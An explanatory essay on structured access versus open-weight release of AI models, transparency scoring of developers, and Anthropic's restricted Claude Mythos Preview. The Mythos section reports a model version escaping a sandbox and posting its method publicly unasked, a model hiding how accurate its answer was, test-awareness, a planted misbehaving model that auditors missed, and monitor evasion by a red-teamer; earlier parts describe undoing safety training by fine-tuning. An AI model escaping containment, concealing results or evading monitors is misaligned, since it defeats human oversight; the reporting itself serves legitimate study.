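# Structured access to AI models, transparency about their safety, and who decides on access

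## What structured access is and the two objections to it

Structured access is a way of letting people use an artificial intelligence model without giving them a copy of it. Typically the developer keeps the model on its own computers, and other people use it over the internet, subject to rules about who may use it and what they may do with it. The alternative is to publish the model so that anyone can download it. Toby Shevlane named the practice in *Structured Access* (2022), when the main example was GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. Critics object that structured access hides a model's dangers from outsiders and lets a private company decide who gets a powerful technology.

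### Basic terms

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the network's performance. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo those refusals.

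Companies that keep their weights private usually offer access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a request to the company's servers, the model runs there, and only the output comes back. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most of these releases leave out training code and training data.

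A system card is a developer's published report on what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks it found. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that the law protects as long as the company takes reasonable care to keep it confidential. The training methods behind a leading model are a typical example. Publishing a system card can expose trade secrets, because a full account of a model's tests may reveal something about its design.

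### How a developer controls use and copying

Shevlane defines structured access as "a controlled interaction with the AI system's capabilities". The developer uses technical and sometimes bureaucratic means to limit how people use, modify and reproduce the software. Shevlane borrows the pattern from other fields such as biology, where some laboratories print DNA to order without letting customers use the printer. Most of this DNA could serve ordinary research, but some sequences might help somebody build a weapon, so the laboratory has to screen the orders.

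Use controls determine who may use a model, for what, and which of its abilities are available. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses could use a software control, such as removing medical text from the training data. This is a blunt control, since the model would presumably also get worse at translating a medicine leaflet. The developer could instead use a procedural control, asking applicants what they want the model for and rejecting those who want diagnoses, but this works only as well as the vetting. Google combined both types in its cloud service for analysing images. The face recognition worked only on a set list of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could switch it on.

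A recent case shows why a developer might move from one kind to the other. Many chatbots refuse to tell anyone which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily, which hinders virologists but makes no difference to the ordinary user. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and chemistry, and offered it at first only to "qualified customers" through a vetting programme. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian retelling of an article in TIME, describes such releases as loosening some of the old refusals for trusted parties. The developer knows more about who is asking, so the model can refuse fewer requests.

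Use controls do little if the user can remove them. Someone with the weights can retrain a model until it stops refusing. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Someone with the training code and data can also rerun the training without the part that penalised unsafe behaviour. Shevlane therefore adds controls on modification and reproduction. A developer can keep the weights and training code private and defend the servers against theft. It can also set a quota on queries, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them. Customers can still fine-tune the model if the developer hosts the process on its own servers and checks the proposed training data first.

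None of this is foolproof. Toh and Jain also cite a team that removed a closed model's protections through a fine-tuning service sold by the model's own company. But they argue that the company can detect such an attack and cut the customer off, which it cannot do to someone working on a downloaded copy.

In principle, the controls could be built into software that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane lists techniques for this, such as adding extra weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone alters them, or encrypting the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key. A self-driving car needs local controls of this kind because it cannot rely on an internet connection. But Shevlane expected them to be difficult to achieve and treated the cloud service as the standard case. Four years later, his expectation still looks right. Bengio and colleagues report that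 major developers have begun to use tamper-resistance methods in their open-weight releases, but that attackers can still disable safeguards by retraining on harmful examples.

### A model as information and as a tool

Before 2022, the debate about releasing AI research was mostly about which code, models and papers to publish. Shevlane thought this framing missed that software is a tool as well as information. People can inspect, copy and pass on a language model's weights, but with the right computer they can also run them to finish an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. A developer can therefore either hand over the file or let people use the model without it, much as a keycard gives access to certain rooms of a building.

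The distinction matters because withholding part of the information about a technology is a poor way to control how people use it. Partial disclosure works for facts, as when a hospital discloses one line of a patient's record and keeps the rest. But model weights and code are closer to instructions, which serve good and bad purposes alike. A recipient given only some of them either knows too little to make the technology work at all or knows enough to use it for any purpose.

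Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, published the model and its training code but withheld the code that makes it produce text, "owing to occasional toxic outputs". (Shevlane says they worried that the output was "often" offensive, which is stronger than their own wording.) Without the withheld code, a user could get no text from the model at all. But the code was standard, and a user who found a substitute online could get everything the model produced, including the toxic replies. The researchers could not have removed only the offensive replies by withholding any part of the package.

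Leaving out the code had some merit, because Zhang and colleagues wanted other researchers to study toxic output, and people able to fill in the missing code were roughly the audience they had in mind. Shevlane grants that such users may be more responsible on average, but he calls the method imprecise and insecure. Zhang and colleagues also used a better method, which their paper mentions in a footnote that Shevlane does not discuss. They ran an invitation-only demonstration of a chatbot with toxicity controls, where visitors could use the chatbot without receiving the model file. This was structured access on a small scale, before the term existed.

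By the same reasoning, Shevlane does not count OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019 as structured access. OpenAI first shared only smaller versions of the model because it believed they would write less convincing fake news. The smaller versions were also worse at everything else, and anyone who downloaded one could use it however they liked.

Structured access also lets a developer restrict or withdraw a model after release. It is hard to foresee how people will use a new technology, and by the time the harm is plain it may be too late to reverse it. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of the chapter, argues that structured access eases this problem because a developer that discovers serious harm can withdraw the model or narrow what it does. In June 2026 Anthropic took two of its leading models offline after the US government restricted foreign access to them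 (Fortune, 2026). An order like that cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual misusers, but a determined person will find the file elsewhere. Licences do not solve the problem either. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but there were reports of military use anyway, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes as a sign that legal terms give little practical security once the weights are public.

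The line between tool and information is not perfectly sharp. Shevlane concedes that using a tool always teaches something about how it works, as a visitor from another planet would learn a little about cars by driving one. At the least, competitors learn that such a tool can be built.

### The range from closed to open

Developers have other options besides lending a model or publishing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

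| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example from the period |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period of time | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from the customer's own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
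| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Structured access is in the middle of this range. Solaiman linked it to the API in particular, because the provider can track what users do and limit how much they do it. She treated gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or even a download. Gating a download gives weak control, though, because researchers share files with each other. A model can also become more open than its developer wanted. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

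The classification has since changed somewhat, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues use seven levels. They drop staged release, which was more a timetable than a kind of access, and add a separate level for fine-tuning through an API. They list Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as examples of the API levels, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open-weight models.

### The two objections

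Each objection is based on a benefit that people lose when a model's weights stay private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with decentralising power and enabling safety research, but also warns that users can trivially disable their external safeguards. A model behind an API does less to decentralise power and enable safety research.

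The first objection concerns research. If only the developer can examine a model, only the developer knows how dangerous it is, and the developer has a product to sell. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* makes this point about commercial services such as ChatGPT, whose operators can keep flaws from public scrutiny. In July 2026 a coalition of technology companies made it too, in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which presents open-source software as an example of transparency because developers anywhere could study and improve it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes the letter's claim that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe", and reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights. Many of the signatories have a commercial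 interest in the outcome, so their argument needs checking, though it shouldn't be dismissed for that reason.

Shevlane replies that structured access need not mean a lack of transparency. Much of the information outsiders need to judge a model's safety would be of little help to anyone trying to rebuild it, so the developer can disclose it. For example, an outside researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and send back the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using "transparency" for public access to information and "openness" for public access to at least the weights. Shevlane could not say in 2022 how deep an analysis of a model's inner workings can go before it reveals the model's design, and he left that as a question for research.

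The objection about power concerns who decides who gets access. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) raised both this objection and the one about transparency over GPT-Rosalind. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a note from a research centre at Georgetown University on the same TIME article, also highlights the question of who should govern access to such models. Vesti.bg repeats a comparison that Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI gave TIME: companies do not get to decide how much toxic pollution they may put in a child's drinking water, because government decides that.

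Shevlane replies that someone other than the developer can make the decisions about access. Governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children without running the shops themselves, and they could regulate access to AI models in the same way. Developers could also delegate the decisions to what Shevlane calls "a trusted and neutral third party".

Both replies show only that keeping weights private does not force a developer into secrecy or sole control. That answers a critic who says it does, but not one who says that companies left to themselves will keep their secrets and their control. Answering the second critic requires evidence of what companies and governments have actually done. Toh and Jain, writing four years after Shevlane, still class structured access among the choices a developer makes about its own product. This understates his proposal but fairly describes ordinary practice.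 They would prefer an independent body to certify how dangerous each model is and set the conditions of access. They compare this with self-assessment by developers, which is fast but unverified, and with legal thresholds, which have authority but are slow and coarse.

### Three questions to ask of a release

Arguments about a particular model tend to mix together who may use it, what outsiders can learn about its safety, and who decides on access. It helps to ask about these one at a time.

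The question of who may use a model covers the permitted purposes and the safeguards as well as the list of users. Permission to use a model is different from the ability to use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers, so many people who may use that model cannot run it on their own equipment. On safety, it matters whether outsiders can check the developer's statements or only read them. The question of who decides includes who can overrule a decision and who can later withdraw access.

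An invented case shows that the answers can vary independently. A company builds a model that plans the manufacture of chemicals. It chooses forty laboratories to use the model and publishes nothing about safety. If it then published a detailed system card and invited university chemists to repeat its tests, outsiders would know far more, but the same forty laboratories would have access and the company would still choose them. If instead it published nothing, but a public agency took over the licensing and happened to approve the same forty, the company would lose its power over access and the public would be no better informed. The company could also sell subscriptions to anyone and still publish nothing, which would widen access without adding transparency.

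The independence would end if the company published the model's weights. Any chemist with the right equipment could then run the model and test it, whether or not the company had released any information about its safety. The agency could still issue licences, but it could no longer keep anyone from using the model.

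## Open-weight models and what they disclose

Open release solves part of the problem of secrecy about safety, because anyone can test a model whose weights are public. But some of the best-known open-weight developers disclose little about how they tested their models for danger, and several companies that keep their weights private disclose more.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers

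The main evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023. The third and latest edition came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. The researchers picked one flagship model from each company and asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company had disclosed, giving a point for each yes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* includes 34 questions about the inputs, such as training data and computing power; 30 about the model itself, including its risks; and 36 about what happens after release. Only one question asks whether the weights are open, so publishing them adds just one point directly.

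Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers gathered public information with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored all the answers and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

The average final score was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Part of the drop since 2024 probably comes from the scoring, because only nine questions stayed exactly the same and the researchers made several others stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. But seven of the nine companies that were scored in both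 years did worse, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

| Flagship model | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50 |
| Closed weights | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 35 |

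(In one passage the paper gives Meta 28 and Anthropic 43, but only 31 and 46 fit its overall average.)

Open-weight developers score 15 points higher on average than closed developers, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that lead. The other three open-weight developers average just under 30, which is below the closed group's average. The type of customer may matter more than whether the weights are open. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to businesses, and the researchers suggest that business customers ask for this information because they take on some of the model's risks. However, Amazon also sells to businesses and scored only 39. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the effect of customer type from the effect of open weights.

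### What Meta and DeepSeek disclosed

The totals also don't show how companies differ in what they disclose. The next table shows the share of points that two open-weight and two closed-weight developers earned on some topics. Most of these topics have only four to seven questions, so a single answer can change a share by 20 percentage points or more.

| Topic | Meta (Llama 4, open) | DeepSeek (R1, open) | OpenAI (o3, closed) | Anthropic (Claude 4, closed) |
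|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Computing used to build it | 22% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 29% | 0% | 71% | 57% |

Meta and DeepSeek disclosed more about how they built their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about risks. This is partly unsurprising, because developers have little reason to hide the architecture of a model that people can download, and a company that runs its model on its own servers has more monitoring to report. But open-weight developers can still publish their risk tests, as IBM's full marks on risks show.

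Anyone with enough hardware can download Llama 4, question it at length and retrain it to see how well its refusals hold up. Meta disclosed the size of the training data, the computing time (7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips) and an estimate of the carbon emissions, but not the mix of languages or subjects in the data. It was not among the four companies that the researchers credited with testing for risks before release and publishing the results at release. Meta wrote no technical report for Llama 4, though its report for the older Llama 2 had listed the harms it considered, such as terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice.

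Meta's decisions about when to release weights are also hard to judge from outside. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1. These figures come from the research firm RedMonk, as reported in the Japanese news article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (@IT, 2026). RedMonk thinks such delays have grown across the industry and the reason for them has shifted from safety reviews to commercial judgement. Someone who downloads the weights can't tell which of the two caused a delay. Meta has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark.

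DeepSeek disclosed how long R1's final training run took, on what hardware, and how it divided computing among its teams. Its safety work is harder to make out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. They looked for five safeguards that still matter once the weights are public:

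- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- training the model to resist tampering
- testing what the model can do after someone has tampered with it
- releasing the model in stages
- making copies traceable

DeepSeek's report on R1 mentioned none of them, though Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean DeepSeek did nothing. An outsider can retrain R1 to test whether its safeguards survive, but this won't show whether DeepSeek ran the same test before release, or what it would have done about a bad result.

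DeepSeek later put R1 through peer review, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, eight months after the weights became available for anyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list this peer review as good practice in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They also cite the *Nature* paper when they warn that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still bypass a model's refusals through prompting.

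Of the ten model families, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a published tampering test. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI trained the model towards biological and cyber misuse and compared the result with other models. This is the most relevant test for an open-weight release, because anyone with the weights can attempt the same training.

Z.AI, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, shows signs of change. It did not respond to the index's researchers, and its report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages and announced its reasons. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at Z.AI. It gives the order of the steps but not the test results or what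 result would have stopped the release.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

A developer that publishes only a model's weights still discloses a lot to outsiders. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that closed development leaves the search for faults to a single company, which may or may not be better at it than a large and varied community. With open weights, anyone can test a developer's claim without applying for access, and a rival laboratory can repeat the experiment.

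A downloaded model also stays the same between experiments. A company can update a model behind an API, so a researcher who repeats a test six months later may get a different result because the model has changed. Companies also place filters between the user and the model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that such filters can distort a user's impression of what the model itself can do. With a downloaded copy, the researcher decides which filters to run, if any.

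The most important advantage of open weights is probably that outsiders can tamper with the model. Tests that only send questions and read the answers show the least a model can do, because a refusal may hide an ability. Retraining the model to stop refusing gives a better estimate of the worst case. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can reject the harmful training data this experiment needs. Open weights also let researchers study a model's internals directly. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones.

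Outsiders can now do this with very capable models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, based on how long open-weight models took to reach earlier top scores. That gap is short, but while it lasts, the newest abilities exist only in models that outsiders can't download.

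Researchers who can test an open-weight model without permission may still worry about its licence. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to leave good-faith safety researchers alone, and that some even put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

### What the weights leave out

Model weights do not come with a record of the training that produced them. Without the training data and code, nobody can repeat the training from the start or check whether a developer removed the material it says it removed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. Developers can release this material, and Mozilla gives the example of a Swiss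 public consortium that released a national model together with its data and training code.

The weights also don't reveal how the developer decided to publish them. A developer that found a serious risk and judged it acceptable could release the same weights as one that never looked for risks. To tell the two apart, outsiders need documents or testimony from the developer, just as they would with a closed model.

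Outside testing of an open-weight model also mostly begins after the weights are released, too late to influence the decision to release them. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The evaluators did this without the weights, so outsiders can criticize closed models too. If they had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the faulty one. Tse and colleagues note that such a correction helps only if the people who built on the model adopt it.

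Open release makes information about misuse harder to get. A company that runs its own model can see users' requests and count attempts at misuse, although it may not publish the figures. Once people run the model on their own machines, nobody has a full record of its use. Developers can look for clues in altered copies that people post online, or in misuse of similar closed models, but Tse and colleagues concede that these clues do not make up for the missing records.

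### Who can afford to look

A model that anyone may download can still be too expensive to run, as the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B shows. DeepSeek V3, on which DeepSeek built R1, was no cheaper. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running V3 in early 2025 took eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each, or about $256,000 before the cost of the servers.

Tampering tests can cost more than ordinary use. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision takes about 810 gigabytes of memory, but fully fine-tuning it takes 3.25 terabytes. Fine-tuning would therefore need about 41 of the 80-gigabyte chips that Solaiman and colleagues used for their estimates, at a total cost of roughly $1 million. Researchers can avoid much of the expense by renting computers or by adjusting only a small part of the model. They can also study a smaller version trained to imitate the original, and the smallest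 such versions of R1 run on a personal computer. But a safeguard may fail in one version and hold in the other.

The largest recent models make this worse. @IT describes Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series as Kimi K3.1 Pro, as too big to run locally in practice. A university group that wants to study such a model may have to pay a hosting company and use it through an API, much as it would use a closed model, though it can switch to another host. Anthropic and Google, whose flagship models are closed, say they give outside researchers free API credits. A group with no budget may therefore find a closed model easier to test than an open one, though only through its API.

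### How much the scores can show

The index gives good evidence that developers who publish their models' weights don't always disclose more than those who keep them private. Alibaba published its weights and scored 26, while Writer kept its weights private and scored 72. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, recommends reporting access, documentation, transparency and auditability separately for similar reasons.

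The exact scores are less reliable. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because they disclosed information that nobody could have found in public sources. DeepSeek and Alibaba might have scored higher if they had taken part, although Meta did take part and still scored 31.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. A company earns the point for publishing a risk evaluation whether the results are reassuring or alarming, and earning it doesn't mean that the results are correct.

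Even IBM's disclosures need checking. For its risk evaluation, IBM listed scores from a safety test on which higher is better, including 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaks of personal information. A reader cannot tell from these scores whether 0.81 is good enough for, say, a hospital. The scores are also labeled Granite 3.0, although IBM's flagship model in the index is Granite 3.3. Anyone who doubts them can run the test on Granite 3.3, because IBM published the model's weights along with the test's code and prompts. None of the other 12 companies published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. To check Llama 4, outsiders would have to design their own test, and to check o3 they would also have to run it through OpenAI's servers.

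## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted use, published safety assessment

Meta released Llama 4 openly but documented it poorly, and Anthropic did almost the reverse with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public, and published two long documents about the model's dangers: a system card and a 60-page report on the risk that the model would act against people's wishes. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* puts the system card at 244 pages and notes that Anthropic had never before published one without selling the model. Shevlane had argued that a company could restrict a model and still be open about its safety, and this is the clearest attempt so far to do both.

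### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at cybersecurity as the main reason for restricting its use. With little human help, the model could find flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about, and it could often turn them into working attacks. This ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing whose terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

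Test results in the card support this. CyberGym is a public set of 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a rough description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of them, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. In another test, Anthropic gave the model 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser and asked it to build an attack that would copy a secret file. The model did this reliably, but nearly every success used the same two flaws, and the test ran without some of Firefox's usual defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

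Anthropic also reported that the model could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system and found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer for running untrusted software). Readers can therefore get some idea of the limits of the danger as well as its size.

The reason for the restriction is clear, but Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model. The decision was a matter of judgement, so an outsider can't predict from the policy what Anthropic would do with the next model.

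### What the documents reveal about misbehaviour

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model, nearly all with earlier versions. In a test, a simulated user told one of these versions to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It broke out and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem using a forbidden method, and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Anthropic found attempts at concealment in fewer than 0.001% of interactions and no clear case in the final version.

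Anthropic also admits that its staff began using the model widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review, when the company did not yet know how risky the early versions were. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the second document, also describes an error in training. During part of training, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. In about 8% of these attempts, the scoring program also had access to the model's written reasoning. Anthropic reads that reasoning to spot bad intentions, but a model scored on its reasoning may learn to write what scores well. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had this effect.

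The same report includes two results that weaken Anthropic's case. Anthropic's auditors failed to detect a model that colleagues had trained to misbehave in certain situations, although the company's monitoring did catch it. When an outside tester attacked the system that monitors Mythos Preview at work, it caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. Anthropic nonetheless puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", mainly because it found no sign that the model has harmful goals of its own.

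Claude Mythos Preview was also, by Anthropic's measures, its best-behaved model. Anthropic explains how a better-behaved model can still pose more risk by comparing it to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice because they hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that a guide's clients can stay off the mountain. The institute thinks the public is more like the passengers on a plane.

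Such findings are easy to overstate. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and, in about 29% of its main behavioural tests, found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test, without writing this down. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The 29% can't show an increase over earlier models, because Anthropic had not applied this method to them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* nevertheless cites the figure right after suggesting that Mythos Preview is more aware of tests than Opus 4.6.

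### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic disclosed little about how it made the model. It describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-generated material, which is consistent with its score of zero for training data in the transparency index.

Anthropic also cut passages from the risk report because some might help people misuse the model and others would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It makes that judgement itself, though it promised to show the full text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. At least ten notes in the public version give intellectual property as the reason for a cut, and none shows how much is missing. Anthropic writes that it left out details of weaknesses in its monitoring so that future models would not learn about them from their training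 data, but the note on that paragraph gives only intellectual property as the reason.

The most important gap concerns why Mythos Preview improved so much. Anthropic's policy sets a danger threshold at AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic combined the results of many tests into one score per model and plotted the scores over time. With Mythos Preview, the line became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend. If AI had caused this acceleration, the model's predecessors might already have crossed the threshold.

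Anthropic concludes that human researchers caused it. The company interviewed the people involved, who confirmed they had made the advances without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research. This is a hard case for Shevlane's reply that developers can disclose much about safety without helping competitors, because the evidence that would reassure the public is itself a trade secret.

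### Claims that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check Anthropic's claims about things other than the model, such as flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaws from the test in the next version, and anyone with the right skills can examine both versions. This confirms that the flaws were real, but not that Mythos Preview exploited them without help.

Outsiders can also check an argument when Anthropic publishes its steps. Anthropic suggests that a model that attacked its maker's systems once would probably do so several times, which would give the monitors more than one chance to catch it. A footnote supports this with a calculation. If the model has *n* good opportunities and attacks independently at each with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). For large *n*, this chance peaks at about 37%, when *p* = 1/*n*. Even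 then, there is about a 63% chance of either no attack or at least two.

The 63% figure is right (although the printed formula lacks a "1 −" at the start), but it doesn't support Anthropic's claim because it includes the 37% chance that the model never attacks. When the model attacks at least once, it attacks exactly once about 58% of the time, and this share is higher at lower attack rates. Anthropic has other reasons to expect repeated attacks, such as how hard it would be for a model to choose its attack rate so precisely. Outside readers could find the problem with the 63% figure only because Anthropic published its calculation as well as its conclusion.

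The CyberGym score is harder to check. The test is public, so a partner with access to the model could in principle repeat it, but other people could not. Anthropic's graph of progress is also hard to check. Outsiders can apply the same method to public test scores, but Anthropic used mostly internal tests, so a different result would not prove Anthropic wrong.

Readers have to take other claims on trust. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and checking this would require the company's internal logs. It also judges that the model isn't close to replacing its senior researchers. This judgment rests mostly on the experience of its staff, and Anthropic concedes that the basis is hard to show to others.

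On 10 April Anthropic corrected the risk report to make clear that one test had covered a key component of its training monitor, not the whole system. Outsiders could not have found this error by reading the report. They can still dispute Anthropic's reasoning, as Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did with the company's argument that it would probably have detected a model with harmful goals.

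### What partners were allowed to share

The Glasswing partners might have given the public a second source of information, but their contracts at first restricted what they could share. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic had initially said it would publish the partners' findings itself. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. His office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) includes the letter. He understood that about forty companies had signed agreements that stopped them from telling other organisations about critical flaws. He argued that a hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals using similar software.

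Anthropic gives a different account. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said Glasswing never had a specific non-disclosure agreement. The partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them, and Anthropic had written it into their contracts. Some secrecy is also sensible, since announcing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers.

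In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their participation and share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, regulators, the makers of open-source software, the media or the public. They still had to follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, these rules typically give the affected party 90 days to fix the problem.

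Babu reports that Anthropic had started informing partners about the change the week before Gottheimer's letter, which Tech Brew dates to a Monday, apparently 18 May. Gottheimer's office presents the change as a response to the letter, but the letter probably did not start it, though it may have encouraged Anthropic to announce it.

The new terms mainly help people whose software has flaws. It is less clear whether a partner could publish criticism of Mythos Preview itself, for example a report that it had deleted files without permission.

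### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that they have the same weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with some safeguards removed, and put Fable 5 on general sale with extra classifiers, programs that screen requests for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's app, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let the older model answer. The split depends on keeping the weights private, because anyone with Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

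Readers can see how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reports that a safeguard handed the work to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts.

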